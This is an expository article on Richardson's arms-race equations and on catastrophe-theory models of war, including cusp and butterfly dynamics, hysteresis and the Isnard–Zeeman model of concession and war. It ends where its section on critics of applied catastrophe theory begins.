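# Sudden jumps, multiple equilibria and hysteresis in models of war and arms racing

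## Equilibrium, stability and Richardson's linear arms race

Mathematical models of conflict describe how the armament or hostility of rival states changes over time, and the conditions under which it settles, rises or falls. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) wrote the best-known model of an arms race, a pair of equations that grew out of work he began while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Since the 1970s, other researchers have built models in which the same rivals, under the same conditions, can settle into either restraint or an arms race, and can jump from one to the other. Some researchers now apply this idea to companies competing to develop AI.

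These later models try to explain why conduct can change in a week when the usual causes of conflict, such as a rival's growing strength or an old grievance over territory, mostly change slowly. Isnard and the mathematician E. C. Zeeman applied catastrophe theory, then a new branch of mathematics, to such cases. They noted that scholars had traditionally thought sudden large variations beyond mathematical treatment, because the available methods assumed continuity. Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory* (1976) recommended the theory for situations where "gradually changing forces or motivations lead to abrupt changes in behavior". The political scientist R. J. Rummel, in *A Catastrophe Theory Model of the Conflict Helix, with Tests*, described another pattern that smooth models handle badly. The same underlying conditions can go with peace or with violence, and which one prevails can depend on whether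 the parties are coming out of peace or out of violence.

In these models, the state variable is the quantity the model explains, such as the level of arms or hostility, and a higher value means more racing. A control factor is an outside condition that changes slowly by comparison, such as threat, grievance or cost. An equilibrium is a state that does not change while the control factors are constant. It is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow.

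An ordinary rocker light switch illustrates all four, as well as bistability and hysteresis. The state variable is the tilt of the rocker, and the control factor is the force of a finger on it. With no finger on it, the switch can rest at "off" or "on", so it has two stable equilibria under the same conditions, which is bistability. Between them is an unstable equilibrium, where the rocker could in principle stand level but the slightest touch would tip it one way or the other. If a finger presses slowly from the "off" side, the rocker at first gives a little, and springs back if the finger lifts. At some force it snaps to "on", and it then stays there until it is pushed in the opposite direction. A system has hysteresis when it jumps back at a different value of the control factor from the one at which it jumped out. Predicting its state requires knowing its history as well as its present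 conditions.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson's model has two state variables, the arms levels x and y of two nations, and it gives the rate at which each changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first term describes a nation's reaction to the other side's arms. The "defence coefficients" k and l are positive, and the larger k is, the faster the first nation arms in response to a given level of arms in the second. The second term slows arming. Its coefficients, a and b, are also positive and represent the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences, so a nation with no rival and no grievance would reduce its arms at a rate proportional to their size. The last terms, g and h, represent grievances, which do not depend on either nation's arms and are negative when a nation is content.

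The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* describe the model's implications for disarmament. If both nations scrap all their arms, x and y are zero, so dx/dt equals g and dy/dt equals h. If both nations still have grievances, both begin to rearm immediately. Mutual disarmament therefore lasts only if both nations are also satisfied. Unilateral disarmament is no more durable, since the other side's arms provoke the disarmed nation to rearm.

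To find the equilibrium, set both rates of change to zero. Each equation then becomes a straight line on a graph of x against y, and two straight lines that are not parallel cross exactly once. They cross at

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

The lines are parallel only when ab = kl. Apart from that special case there is always one equilibrium and never two.

Whether the equilibrium is stable depends on the same quantity, ab − kl. Any disturbance from equilibrium is the sum of two parts, each proportional to e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (a + b)λ + ab − kl = 0. The two solutions are ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]. Both are real, so arms do not oscillate around the equilibrium, and one is always negative. The other is negative when ab exceeds kl, so every disturbance dies out, and positive when kl exceeds ab, so some disturbances grow without limit.

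We can see why stability requires ab > kl without solving the equations. If the first nation adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the second will eventually add l/b units, and the first will then want (k/a)(l/b) more. If that product is below one, which is equivalent to ab > kl, each round of increases is smaller than the last and the increases die out. If it is above one, each round is larger.

The grievances do not appear in the stability condition. They affect where the equilibrium lies, but its stability depends on the reactions and the brakes. A stable equilibrium need not be peaceful or cheap, since two aggrieved nations may settle at a very high level of arms.

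An invented example shows the difference between a stable and an unstable equilibrium. Two identical nations with k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and grievances g = h = 10 have a stable equilibrium at 10 units of arms each. Both end up at 10 whether they start at zero, 11 or 30. If the nations react more strongly, with k = l = 3, but are content with each other, so that g = h = −10, and a and b are unchanged, the equilibrium is still 10 each but is now unstable. If both start at 11, the excess of one unit grows as e^t, and after three years each side has about 30. If both start at 9, the shortfall grows in the same way, and each side reaches zero in about 2.3 years. When the two start at different levels, the outcome in this symmetrical case depends on their total. They race if it is above 20, as with 15 and 6, and eventually disarm if it is below 20, as with 15 and 4.

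So the nations in the second pair can race even though neither wishes the other ill. Richardson thought that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions (g and h) was really due to defensiveness (k and l).

Richardson also tried a version in which each nation reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of to the rival's arsenal, replacing ky with K(y − x). That version is stable whatever the coefficients, because a nation that pulls ahead loses its reason to keep arming. He judged it inadequate as a description because arms races do occur, though he did not doubt that this sort of rivalry had some effect. The tipping point in his main model therefore comes from the assumption that a rival's weapons alarm a nation even when it has more of its own.

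### The race before 1914

If the equilibrium is unstable and both sides have grievances, the formulas make x₀ and y₀ negative, which makes no sense for a stock of weapons. This happens because the model leaves out co-operation, even though nations trade, travel and correspond while they threaten one another. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938), a letter to *Nature*, therefore redefines x as threats minus co-operation. In money terms, x becomes U − U₀, where U is one side's defence budget and U₀ is its exports to the other side, and y likewise becomes V − V₀. A negative x then means that co-operation outweighs threat.

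This allowed him to confront the model with figures. He treated France and Russia as one party and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Since the two alliances were of similar size he set k = l and a = b, and he assumed that trade stayed constant. Adding the two equations gives

d(U + V)/dt = (k − a)[(U + V) − T], with T = U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − a)

T is the threshold. If k exceeds a, combined spending above T rises ever faster and spending below T falls. If the equation holds, a plot of the yearly rise in spending against its level should be a straight line. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives budgets that yield four such points. The best line through them has a slope of about 0.73 a year and meets the spending axis at about £195 million. The last column below, calculated by subtraction, shows how spending moved relative to that threshold.

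| Year | Combined budgets (£ million) | Rise to next year | Excess over 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 23.8 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 50.3 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | – | 94.0 |

The excess more than doubled every year, as expected with an unstable equilibrium. Richardson was "incredulous about the marvelously good fit" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point*) and concluded that foreign politics had then been somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man". From the graph, he put the threshold between an arms race and a decline at £194 million, the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, about £5 million above that threshold.

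That is a lot to conclude from four points, especially when a straight line has two free parameters to fit them. The table also omits Britain. A more serious problem is that other processes produce the same curve. The economist Ron Smith, in a chapter of the collection edited by Gleditsch (2020), *Lewis Fry Richardson*, points out that spending may grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, without any reaction to the rival, or because both countries are reacting to a third. The fit therefore shows that combined spending accelerated in a regular way, but not that k and l were the reason. Smith also reports that later attempts to estimate equations of Richardson's type from military budgets have found little evidence of stable ones. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 looked more promising, but the relation seems to have broken down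 after that, about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

### A tipping point without a second resting state

Even if the fit were beyond dispute, the linear model could not explain a jump from lasting restraint to lasting racing. When ab exceeds kl, the equilibrium moves in proportion to the grievances, so a slow change in these control factors changes arms levels gradually, and reversing it restores the earlier levels. In the first invented example, raising g and h by one unit each raises each side's arms by one unit, and lowering them again brings arms back down.

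Changing the reaction coefficients k and l has a more dramatic effect. Suppose a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, and k and l increase together. When both are 1, the equilibrium is 10 units of arms for each nation. It rises to 20 at 1.5 and 100 at 1.9, and at 2 it no longer exists. Beyond that point, arms grow without limit from any starting level of zero or more. A small increase in k and l past 2 therefore changes the outcome completely, but it does not move the nations to a new level at which they could stay.

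When kl exceeds ab, history does matter. In the second invented pair, where the threshold is 10 each, suppose both nations are at 9 and disarming. If a quarrel reduces their goodwill from 10 to 8, the threshold also falls to 8 and they start to rearm. If the quarrel ends after they have passed 10, the threshold returns to 10 but the race continues. This resembles hysteresis because reversing the cause does not reverse the effect. However, the equations contain no high level of arms at which the race levels off, so the nations cannot settle at such a level or jump back from it.

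Adding a floor and a ceiling to the model would give an unstable race two resting states, since arms cannot fall below zero and no government can spend more than it has. But these states would come entirely from the outside limits, and one could infer little about threat or grievance from their positions. For the reactions themselves to produce two stable levels, the straight lines must curve so that they can cross three times, with an unstable crossing between two stable ones. Later arms equations do this, and the cusp surface of catastrophe theory does so in a more general form.

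### Racing is not war

Richardson's equations describe arms, or threats, and include no decision to use force. Richardson thought a runaway race was likely to end in fighting, but a critic, Professor Piaggio, objected that infinite spending more naturally meant bankruptcy. Richardson replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt in an arms race, and that the strain of mutual threats could grow until the outbreak of war came as a relief. Paul Diehl, a political scientist who reviews this exchange in Gleditsch's collection, finds both outcomes implausible as strict readings of the model and notes that Richardson never says at what point the race turns into war. That seems right, because the equations let arms grow without limit and set no level at which war begins.

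Arms races do not always lead to war, and many wars seem to have started without one. Richardson found that historians mention an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, although he suspected that they had overlooked some. His best case was the race before 1914, but Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, writes that historians today do not explain the outbreak of that war as simply the result of tensions caused by the arms race. Diehl describes a rough consensus that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but notes that scholars still dispute whether they cause wars or are merely a symptom of the hostility that does.

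A jump in arms and a jump into war are therefore different events, and models of conflict differ in which one they explain. The state variable in Richardson's model is armament or net threat, while in Rummel's it is the intensity of conflict, on a scale from accusations through low-level violence to total war. A jump in Rummel's model can therefore be an outbreak of fighting. Evidence that military budgets have two stable levels would not show that peace and war are two stable states, or vice versa.

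In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) counted only three great arms races. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939, and the third was still going on. He thought three cases were too few for a reliable statistical conclusion, and he called describing large groups with deterministic equations a caricature, though an instructive one. The third race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended about four decades later without a war between them.

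## How the cusp turns gradual change into a sudden jump

The simplest equation in which the reactions themselves produce two stable levels has a single state variable, x, and two control factors, a and b:

dx/dt = a + bx − x³

Here x is the distance of a country, or of two rivals together, from some middle level of arming, with negative values for restraint and positive values for racing. The constant a pushes x up or down regardless of its current value. When b is positive, the term bx pushes x further from the middle in whichever direction it already lies. Richardson's unstable race reinforces itself in the same way and grows without limit, but here the cubic term stops the growth because x³ eventually outgrows bx in both directions.

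It helps to picture the motion on a landscape. Let the height of the ground at x be

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

The speed dx/dt is then minus the slope of the ground, so x moves like a ball in thick syrup, which always rolls downhill and stops where the ground is level. V is the potential. The bottom of a valley is a stable equilibrium and the top of a hill is an unstable one. Changing a tilts the landscape, and raising b above zero creates a hill in the middle.

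### Where the folds lie

At an equilibrium, a + bx − x³ = 0, so a = x³ − bx. If b is zero or negative, x³ − bx always rises with x, so each value of a gives exactly one equilibrium, and a gradual change in a moves the state gradually. If b is positive, the curve x³ − bx rises, falls and rises again. A horizontal line at height a cuts the curve three times when a lies between the heights of its two turning points. The outer crossings are valleys and the middle one is the hilltop.

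The turning points are the folds. The slope of the curve, 3x² − b, is zero there, so x = ±√(b/3). Putting these values back into a = x³ − bx gives

a = ±2(b/3)^(3/2)

Restraint ends at the positive value of a, where x = −√(b/3), and racing ends at the negative value, where x = +√(b/3). Both values of a satisfy 27a² = 4b³. On a graph of a against b, this curve has two branches that meet at a sharp point at the origin, the cusp that gives the model its name. There are two stable states inside the curve and one outside it. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, derives the same curve with the two letters exchanged and the signs reversed.

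### The jump out and the jump back

Suppose b = 3, which puts the folds at a = 2 and a = −2. Solving a + 3x − x³ = 0 for several values of a gives these equilibria:

| a | Restraint (stable) | Hilltop (unstable) | Racing (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | – | – |
| −2 | −2.00 | 1.00 (meets racing) | 1.00 (vanishes) |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
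| 2 | −1.00 (vanishes) | −1.00 (meets restraint) | 2.00 |
| 3 | – | – | 2.10 |

If the system starts in restraint at a = 0 and a rises slowly, x drifts from −1.73 to −1.53 as a reaches 1, and to −1 as a reaches 2. There the valley disappears, and x jumps to the only remaining equilibrium, at 2. The last tiny increase in a moves x by 3 units, about four times as far as the whole earlier rise did.

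If a then falls, the restraint valley reappears as soon as a is below 2, but x stays in the other valley. When a is back at 0, x is 1.73 instead of its original −1.73. x returns to the restraint valley only when a reaches −2, where x drops from 1 to −2. Reversing the jump therefore requires a to fall by 4, twice the rise of 2 that caused it.

The jump is sudden only compared with the drift of a. If a rises to 2.01 and stops, the ground near x = −1 is almost level, and the state takes about nine units of time to get from −1 to 1, compared with less than one when a is 3. A brief rise past the fold may therefore do no lasting harm. If a drops back to 1.9 while x is still below −0.81, the hilltop for that value of a, the state returns to restraint, but if x has already passed −0.81, it continues to racing.

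A shock can also push the state over the hilltop before *a* reaches the fold. The shock must exceed 1.73 at *a* = 0, 1.18 at *a* = 1, and 0.37 at *a* = 1.9.

With b = 0.75 the folds are much closer together, at a = 0.25 and a = −0.25. As a rises from 0, x drifts from −0.87 to −0.5 in the restraint state, then jumps to 1 at a = 0.25. When a falls again, racing lasts until a = −0.25, where x drops from 0.5 to −1. In general, x jumps by 3√(b/3), and the width of the hysteresis, measured between the folds, is 4(b/3)^(3/2). Dividing b by four therefore halves the jump but cuts the width of the hysteresis to an eighth, here from 4 to 0.5.

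### Normal and splitting factors

Zeeman calls a the normal factor because x rises with a when b is low. He calls b the splitting factor because increasing it moves the two stable states further apart. A strip of cardboard held between finger and thumb illustrates both. The splitting factor is the compression on the ends of the strip, which forces it to bow up or down when strong enough. The normal factor is the pressure on the middle. If the strip is bowed upwards, enough pressure makes it snap down.

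Some models instead use two conflicting factors, each favouring a different outcome. In Zeeman's model of aggression in dogs these are rage and fear, and in his model of war they are threat and cost. A dog that is both enraged and frightened may attack or flee, but it is unlikely to do nothing. Roughly, the difference between the two factors acts as a and their sum acts as b. Changing one factor therefore changes both the balance between the two states and the distance between them.

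Lowering the splitting factor, b, can also end a race by weakening the self-reinforcement. With b = 3 and a = −0.5, a society that is already racing stays at about x = 1.64. If a remains the same but b falls to about 1.19, the racing equilibrium disappears and the state drops into restraint. If b stayed at 3, a would have to fall to −2 to end the race.

The state can also move from racing to restraint without a jump if the path goes around the point of the cusp. Starting from racing at a = 2 and b = 3, lowering b to −3 moves x smoothly from 2 to 0.60. Lowering a to −2 then takes x to −0.60, and raising b back to 3 takes it to −2, which is restraint. Zeeman gives the physical counterpart of a liquid that turns into a gas without boiling when temperature and pressure follow a suitable path.

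### A machine made of cardboard and rubber bands

Zeeman invented a simple machine that jumps in this way. A cardboard disk turns on a pivot at its centre. Two rubber bands, each about as long unstretched as the disk is wide, pull on the same point near its edge. The far end of one band is fixed to a board, and the experimenter moves the far end of the second by hand. The position of the hand gives the two control factors, and the angle of the disk is the state variable. The potential is the energy in the stretched bands, and friction brings the disk to rest where that energy is at a minimum.

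In most places the disk follows the hand smoothly. But in a region opposite the fixed end, a small movement of the hand can make the disk swing abruptly from one side to the other. If the experimenter marks the position of the hand at every swing, the marks form a diamond with curved sides and four sharp corners, called cusps.

Zwick (1978), in *Dialectics and Catastrophe*, follows the hand across one of these cusps. At first the energy curve has one valley. When the hand crosses the near edge of the cusp, the curve develops a kink that deepens into a second valley. Further on, the two valleys are equally deep, and then the new one is deeper, but the disk stays in the old one because a hill still separates them. The disk swings only at the far edge, where the old valley disappears. If the hand goes back the same way, the disk swings at the near edge instead. If the hand enters and leaves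 the cusp by the same edge, the disk does not swing.

*Elastica catastrophe machine* (2020) sets out the theory of a later version that uses an elastic rod and may have more or fewer than four corners. The designers adjust its dimensions so that the rod snaps repeatedly and shows hysteresis.

### Five marks of a cusp

Zeeman lists five properties of systems with a cusp: two modes of behaviour, sudden transitions, hysteresis, an inaccessible middle and divergence. The example with b = 3 has all of them. There are two modes between a = −2 and a = 2. The transitions at the folds are sudden, and they happen at different values of a, which is hysteresis. The middle is inaccessible because the state cannot rest between −1 and 1, except when balanced exactly on the hilltop.

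Divergence means that a tiny initial difference can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose two countries both have b = −1, but one has a = 0.01 and the other has a = −0.01. Their states differ by only about 0.02. If b rises slowly to 3 in both, the first country ends up racing at about 1.73 and the second restrained at about −1.73. Neither country has jumped, and their circumstances are still almost identical.

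If a process shows one of the five marks, Zeeman advises looking for the other four and treating the process as a candidate for a cusp model if more than one turns up. This is a reasonable way to find candidates but a weak test. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, notes that every mark except divergence can occur in the simpler fold model, which has one control factor. Sudden transitions with hysteresis are therefore evidence of folds, but give little indication of whether a splitting factor exists. Some of the marks can also have more ordinary causes. For example, data on many countries will show two modes if the sample mixes two kinds of country.

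### When the jump happens

In the description so far, the system stays in its valley until that valley disappears. This is the delay rule, and it follows from the equation because x can only move downhill. Under the alternative, the Maxwell rule, the system moves to the other valley as soon as that one is deeper.

In the symmetric case, reversing the signs of both x and a leaves V unchanged, so the two valleys are equally deep at a = 0 and the Maxwell rule puts both jumps there. With b = 3, the state jumps from −1.73 to 1.73 when a rises past zero and back again when a falls past zero. The jump is slightly larger than under the delay rule, but there is no hysteresis. Changing b still changes the size of the jump, but no longer changes the value of a at which it happens.

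Water can follow either rule. It usually boils and condenses at the same temperature and pressure, as the Maxwell rule requires. But with care, one can heat liquid water well past its boiling point or cool vapour below the point where it normally condenses. Zeeman attributes the usual behaviour to averaging over many particles. Zwick adds that if a system consists of many units that switch independently, the total can change smoothly even though every unit jumps.

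Which rule suits a society depends on the size of the shocks compared with the height of the hill. With b = 3, the hilltop's height above the restraint valley falls from 2.25 at a = 0 to 0.78 at a = 1 and zero at a = 2. A government that rarely reconsiders its policy could remain in a shallow valley for years, as under the delay rule, while one that suffers frequent large upsets would leave earlier, closer to the point given by the Maxwell rule.

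A modeller who picks the delay rule therefore also picks hysteresis. The systems scientist Casti (1983), in *Topological Methods for Social and Behavioral Systems*, models international crises with military action as the state variable and perceived threat and decision time as the control factors. He adopts the delay rule because the crisis-management literature indicates that the jump into a crisis differs from the jump out. That is a sensible reason, but it makes hysteresis an assumption of his model, so finding hysteresis in the model's behaviour is no evidence for the model.

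### What Thom's theorem proves

The case for using the equation with x³ rests on a theorem by the French mathematician René Thom, who founded catastrophe theory in the 1960s. In Robbin's version for two control factors and any number of state variables, a generic potential near an equilibrium is equivalent to one of three forms: an ordinary equilibrium that persists as conditions change, a fold or a cusp. For up to four control factors, there are seven types of catastrophe.

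Two potentials are equivalent if a smooth, possibly nonlinear, change of the state and control coordinates turns one into the other, apart from an added term that depends only on the control factors. The word "generic" excludes exceptional potentials. Every potential has generic ones arbitrarily close to it, and a generic potential stays generic after any small enough change.

The cusp needs two control factors, roughly because a small disturbance to the potential x⁴ adds only two terms that cannot be removed or ignored. Shifting the origin of x removes any x³ term, smoothly stretching the axis absorbs the fifth and higher powers, and a constant does not affect the slope. That leaves the x² and x terms, whose coefficients are b and a respectively, up to sign and scale.

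The theorem explains why a rough model can still have the right shape. Robbin had no good formula for the energy in the machine's rubber bands, so he postulated one that was easy to work with. If all the blends between two energy formulas are generic, the formulas are equivalent and give the same kinds of jump. The theorem also allows a model of something complicated to have only one or two essential state variables, since the rest play no part in the jumps. Casti regards this as the main reason to expect catastrophe theory to be useful in the social sciences.

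Its assumptions are harder to justify for a society than for a disk and two rubber bands. One assumption is that a potential exists. A model with a single state variable always has one, but a model with several may not. Richardson's two-nation equations have a potential after a change of units. With three nations, changing units works only if the product of the reaction coefficients around the triangle is the same in both directions, and there is no particular reason why it should be. Casti explains that modellers in physics can often start from a known law, while those in the social sciences usually just postulate that a potential exists. He calls the second approach "metaphysical" and uses it in his own model of crises.

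Without a potential, folds and cusps can still occur, but the theorem no longer rules out other kinds of discontinuity. In an encyclopedia article on catastrophe theory, the mathematician Tim Poston mentions the onset of oscillation or chaos, neither of which is on Thom's list. Rosser reports that critics made the same point and also objected to models that use time as a control factor, which the theory does not permit. So Zeeman went too far when he wrote that a catastrophe must describe any process in which a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect.

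The theorem is also local, meaning that it describes only the neighbourhood of one equilibrium. It does not determine how far the cusp extends or whether there are other cusps elsewhere. Poston says that social scientists have often overlooked both this limit and the changes of coordinates. These changes matter because nobody measures a, b or x directly. Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, treat all three as unknown smooth functions of the quantities that researchers do measure, and approximate each by a weighted sum of those quantities. Smooth changes of coordinates preserve the number of stable states, but not distances or the symmetry about a = 0. The theorem therefore cannot be used to calculate how much extra threat would start a race, or how far threat must fall to end it. Estimating those amounts requires data, which will contain random disturbances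 that the deterministic theory leaves out.

The theorem also does not identify the control factors or determine how they move. Casti points out that a full model needs separate equations for a and b, which may themselves respond to x. In Zeeman's model of the stock market, the splitting factor is the share of stock held by speculators. A crash discourages speculation and so lowers that share, which is why prices can recover smoothly after falling suddenly. An arms race could have the opposite feedback if racing increased the threat each side perceived. That would raise a and make the race harder to end, but whether it happens depends on how states and their governments behave.

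Even if a society met all the theorem's assumptions, it might not be near a fold or a cusp, because the theorem's list also includes ordinary equilibria, which shift smoothly as conditions change.

### The butterfly and a third stable state

The cusp has no stable middle between restraint and racing. Thom's list for four control factors includes a form that can have one, the butterfly:

dx/dt = a + bx + cx² + dx³ − x⁵

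The butterfly catastrophe has the potential x⁶/6 − dx⁴/4 − cx³/3 − bx²/2 − ax. The normal factor a and the splitting factor b also appear in the cusp. The bias factor c shifts the cusp to one side and distorts it, and the butterfly factor d allows a third valley.

With a = c = 0, b = −4 and d = 5, the right-hand side is −x(x² − 1)(x² − 4), which has stable equilibria at −2, 0 and 2 and unstable ones at −1 and 1. Zeeman interprets a stable middle state, like the one at 0, as a compromise, which in his model of war is negotiation.

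When a and c are zero, there are three stable states only if d is positive and b lies between −d²/4 and 0. That range runs from −0.25 to 0 when d = 1, and from −6.25 to 0 when d = 5. A larger butterfly factor therefore allows a compromise alongside the extremes under a wider range of conditions. A strong bias counteracts this because, as Zeeman describes it, one side of the region where the compromise exists shrinks and eventually disappears as the bias increases.

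A society may keep racing long after a compromise becomes possible, and then adopt it suddenly. Suppose a society is racing with d = 5 and b falls slowly from a positive value. The middle state, which represents compromise, becomes stable when b passes zero, but under the delay rule the society keeps racing until b reaches −6.25, and then jumps from about 1.58 to 0.

The difficulty for anyone who wants to bring about a compromise is identifying the butterfly factor. Zwick uses the butterfly to describe how conflicts are resolved, but he concedes that Thom's theory does not explain the conditions under which a cusp can become a butterfly, or at least not in a way that a general reader could follow.

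## The Isnard–Zeeman model of war and its critics

In a 1976 chapter, Isnard and Zeeman used the cusp to model how a nation moves between concession and war. Zeeman summarised the model in his article of the same year. They wanted to describe qualitatively the points at which a small change in one quantity causes a large change in another, and did not try to forecast particular wars.

The state variable, x, is the nation's action. It ranges from surrender and appeasement at the low end, through neutrality, blockades and other limited military responses, to full-scale attack. The two control factors are threat, which favours fighting, and cost, which favours giving way.

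Public opinion connects these factors to the nation's action. When threat and cost are both high, opinion often splits into "hawks", who want to attack, and "doves", who want to surrender, with few people in between. The government continually adjusts its policy to gain support, so on a graph of support against policy, it moves up the curve until it reaches a peak. The peaks are the stable equilibria, so the potential V in the previous section corresponds to the negative of support.

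The model makes four assumptions: a nation's possible actions lie on a single line, threat and cost determine how much support each action has, high threat and high cost together divide opinion, and the government moves from its current action in whichever direction increases support.

### Three paths across the cusp

Zeeman gives no formula for turning threat and cost into the normal factor a and the splitting factor b. The one used here, based on their difference and their sum, is an invented example. Let T be threat and C be cost, both measured from zero in arbitrary units, and let

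a = 2(T − C), b = T + C − 2

The equilibria are the solutions of a + bx − x³ = 0. With no threat (T = 0) and no cost (C = 0), the only equilibrium is neutrality, at x = 0. Two stable policies can exist only if T + C is above 2.

Suppose first that cost stays at 2 while threat changes:

| Threat | Concession (stable) | War (stable) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.59 | – |
| 1 | −1.52 | – |
| 1.61 | −1.46 | 0.73 (vanishes below this) |
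| 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | −1.32 | 1.75 |
| 3 | −1.00 (vanishes above this) | 2.00 |
| 4 | – | 2.38 |

As threat rises from 0 to 3, the nation keeps making concessions, which become slightly smaller. Just above 3, the peak of support for concession disappears, and the nation suddenly goes to war. If the threat then recedes, the war continues until it falls to about 1.6. Zeeman likewise writes that a threatened nation may concede repeatedly, but that past some limit any further threat provokes a declaration of war.

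Zeeman's second path runs in the opposite direction: a nation at war faces rising costs and may escalate, until at some limit it suddenly surrenders. In the invented example, if threat stays at 2 and cost rises past 3, x drops from 1 to −2, but the nation does not escalate first. Raising cost alone never produces escalation followed by surrender, because each extra unit of cost lowers a by 2 and raises bx by x, which pushes the nation towards more fighting only if x is already above 2. A nation above that level keeps escalating and never surrenders, however high the cost, while one below it scales back the war until it suddenly surrenders.

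The nation can escalate before surrendering if threat also rises for a time. Suppose it starts with a threat of 2 and no cost, where x is 1.59. If threat rises to 2.5 and cost to 1, x rises to 1.78. If cost alone then keeps rising, x drifts down to 1.35 and, when cost reaches about 4.95, drops to −2.69. Escalation followed by surrender could also occur if threat and cost were nonlinearly related to a and b, which Thom's theorem permits. The cusp is therefore consistent with this sequence but does not predict it.

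The third path is divergence. Zeeman imagines two equally strong nations with similar public opinion, in which one government becomes increasingly aggressive and the other increasingly submissive. In the example, this happens as threat and cost rise together from 0 to 2.5, if threat is always 0.01 above cost in one nation and 0.01 below it in the other. This is hard to test, because nobody can measure threat or cost to within 1%. Whenever two similar nations behaved differently, a defender of the model could attribute the result to a difference too small to detect.

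The model also suggests ending a confrontation by reducing threat and cost together. In a related model of two people arguing, where the control factors are anger and fear, Zeeman similarly advises stating one's case and then leaving, so that emotions can subside and the other person can think rationally again. In the example, the two stable policies move from −1.41 and 1.41 when threat and cost are both 2 to −0.71 and 0.71 when both are 1.25, and they merge at neutrality when both are 1. A nation at war could therefore return to neutrality without a jump, even if the balance between threat and cost never changed.

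### Why the nearest peak?

The war outlasts the threat that caused it only if the government stays on its present peak until that peak disappears. In the catastrophe machine, the rubber bands pull the disk back whenever it starts to turn towards the other position. Zeeman recognised that models of behaviour also need something to hold the system in its current state, which he called the dynamic. He suggested that stable patterns of activity in the brain do this for the moods of people and animals. Before introducing that hypothesis, he conceded that these models were only "phenomenological" and could not yet explain the behaviour.

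In the war model, the dynamic is the government's sensitivity to its constituents' will. This explains why the government prefers more support to less, but not why it should settle for the nearest peak in support when another policy would be more popular.

Suppose each citizen in an invented population favours one policy. The doves' preferences form a bell curve centred on −2 and the hawks' form one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Support for a policy is proportional to the number of citizens who favour it. The government starts at the doves' peak, and the hawks' share of the population slowly grows.

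Under the delay rule, the government makes only small changes that increase its support, so it stays near the doves' peak until hawks make up 98.7% of the population. Once it has gone to war, it continues until doves make up 98.7%. Under the Maxwell rule, it adopts whichever policy has the most support, so it switches at 50% in both directions and the hysteresis disappears.

If the government instead follows the median citizen, who has half the population on either side, policy changes smoothly, without a jump. It moves from about −1 to about 1 as the hawks' share rises from 40% to 60%. At 50%, policy is a compromise at 0, which few citizens favour.

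The figure of 98.7% is hard to reconcile with a government that is supposed to be sensitive to public opinion. It falls as the two camps move closer together, to 81% when they are centred on −1.5 and 1.5 and 62% at −1.25 and 1.25. At −1 and 1, or closer, there is only one peak. Citizens' willingness to compromise has a similar effect. If they also give some support to policies near their own, the valley between the camps fills in, and with enough tolerance the peaks merge even when the camps are far apart. The model therefore produces two peaks only if citizens dislike compromise as well as disagree.

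A government might stay on a lower peak for a while for several reasons. It can see how people react to small changes in its current policy, but it has to guess how they would react to a war that has not started. Its ministers and core supporters probably hold views close to its current policy, and public commitments make it embarrassing to reverse course. But an opposition party has an incentive to adopt the other policy once that policy is more popular. An election can then replace a government of doves with one of hawks at about the point given by the Maxwell rule. If so, hysteresis should be stronger in countries without competitive elections, or when the next election is far off. Researchers could in principle check this.

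Zeeman finds hysteresis in the delays before nations declare war or surrender. But a delay in time is weak evidence for it, because governments need time to deliberate and mobilise, and may wait in the hope of a settlement. To show hysteresis, one would have to measure the threat when the war began and when it ended, and find it higher at the start. One would also have to rule out that the fighting itself had changed opinion. If casualties turned doves into hawks, a war could outlast its original cause even under a government that always chose the most popular policy.

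Zeeman's model of territorial fish comes closer to a testable prediction. Its control factors are the size of an intruding fish and the distance from the nest. A fish that meets a larger one while foraging flees towards its nest, but turns to fight once it crosses a "defence" perimeter. A fish that starts at its nest chases the intruder outwards and gives up at an "attack" perimeter. The model predicts that the defence perimeter is smaller than the attack perimeter. If measurements showed that the two coincided, the delay rule would be wrong for those fish. Zeeman also says the model accounts for the observation that, in a mating pair, the partner nearer the nest defends it more vigorously. This observation is weaker support, since any model in which boldness decreases with distance would imply the same.

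### The attack on applied catastrophe theory

The war model soon became a target in a wider dispute. In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann criticised applied catastrophe theory in *Nature*. In *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, Poston (1978) remarks that correspondents to the journal pointed out "many errors, misquotations" in their article, and that Zahler added some new ones in his answer, *Catastrophe theory reply* (1978). Poston worked on catastrophe theory himself, so he was hardly a neutral judge. Rosser mentions a 1979 satire of the two critics, published under the names "Fussbudget and Snarler".

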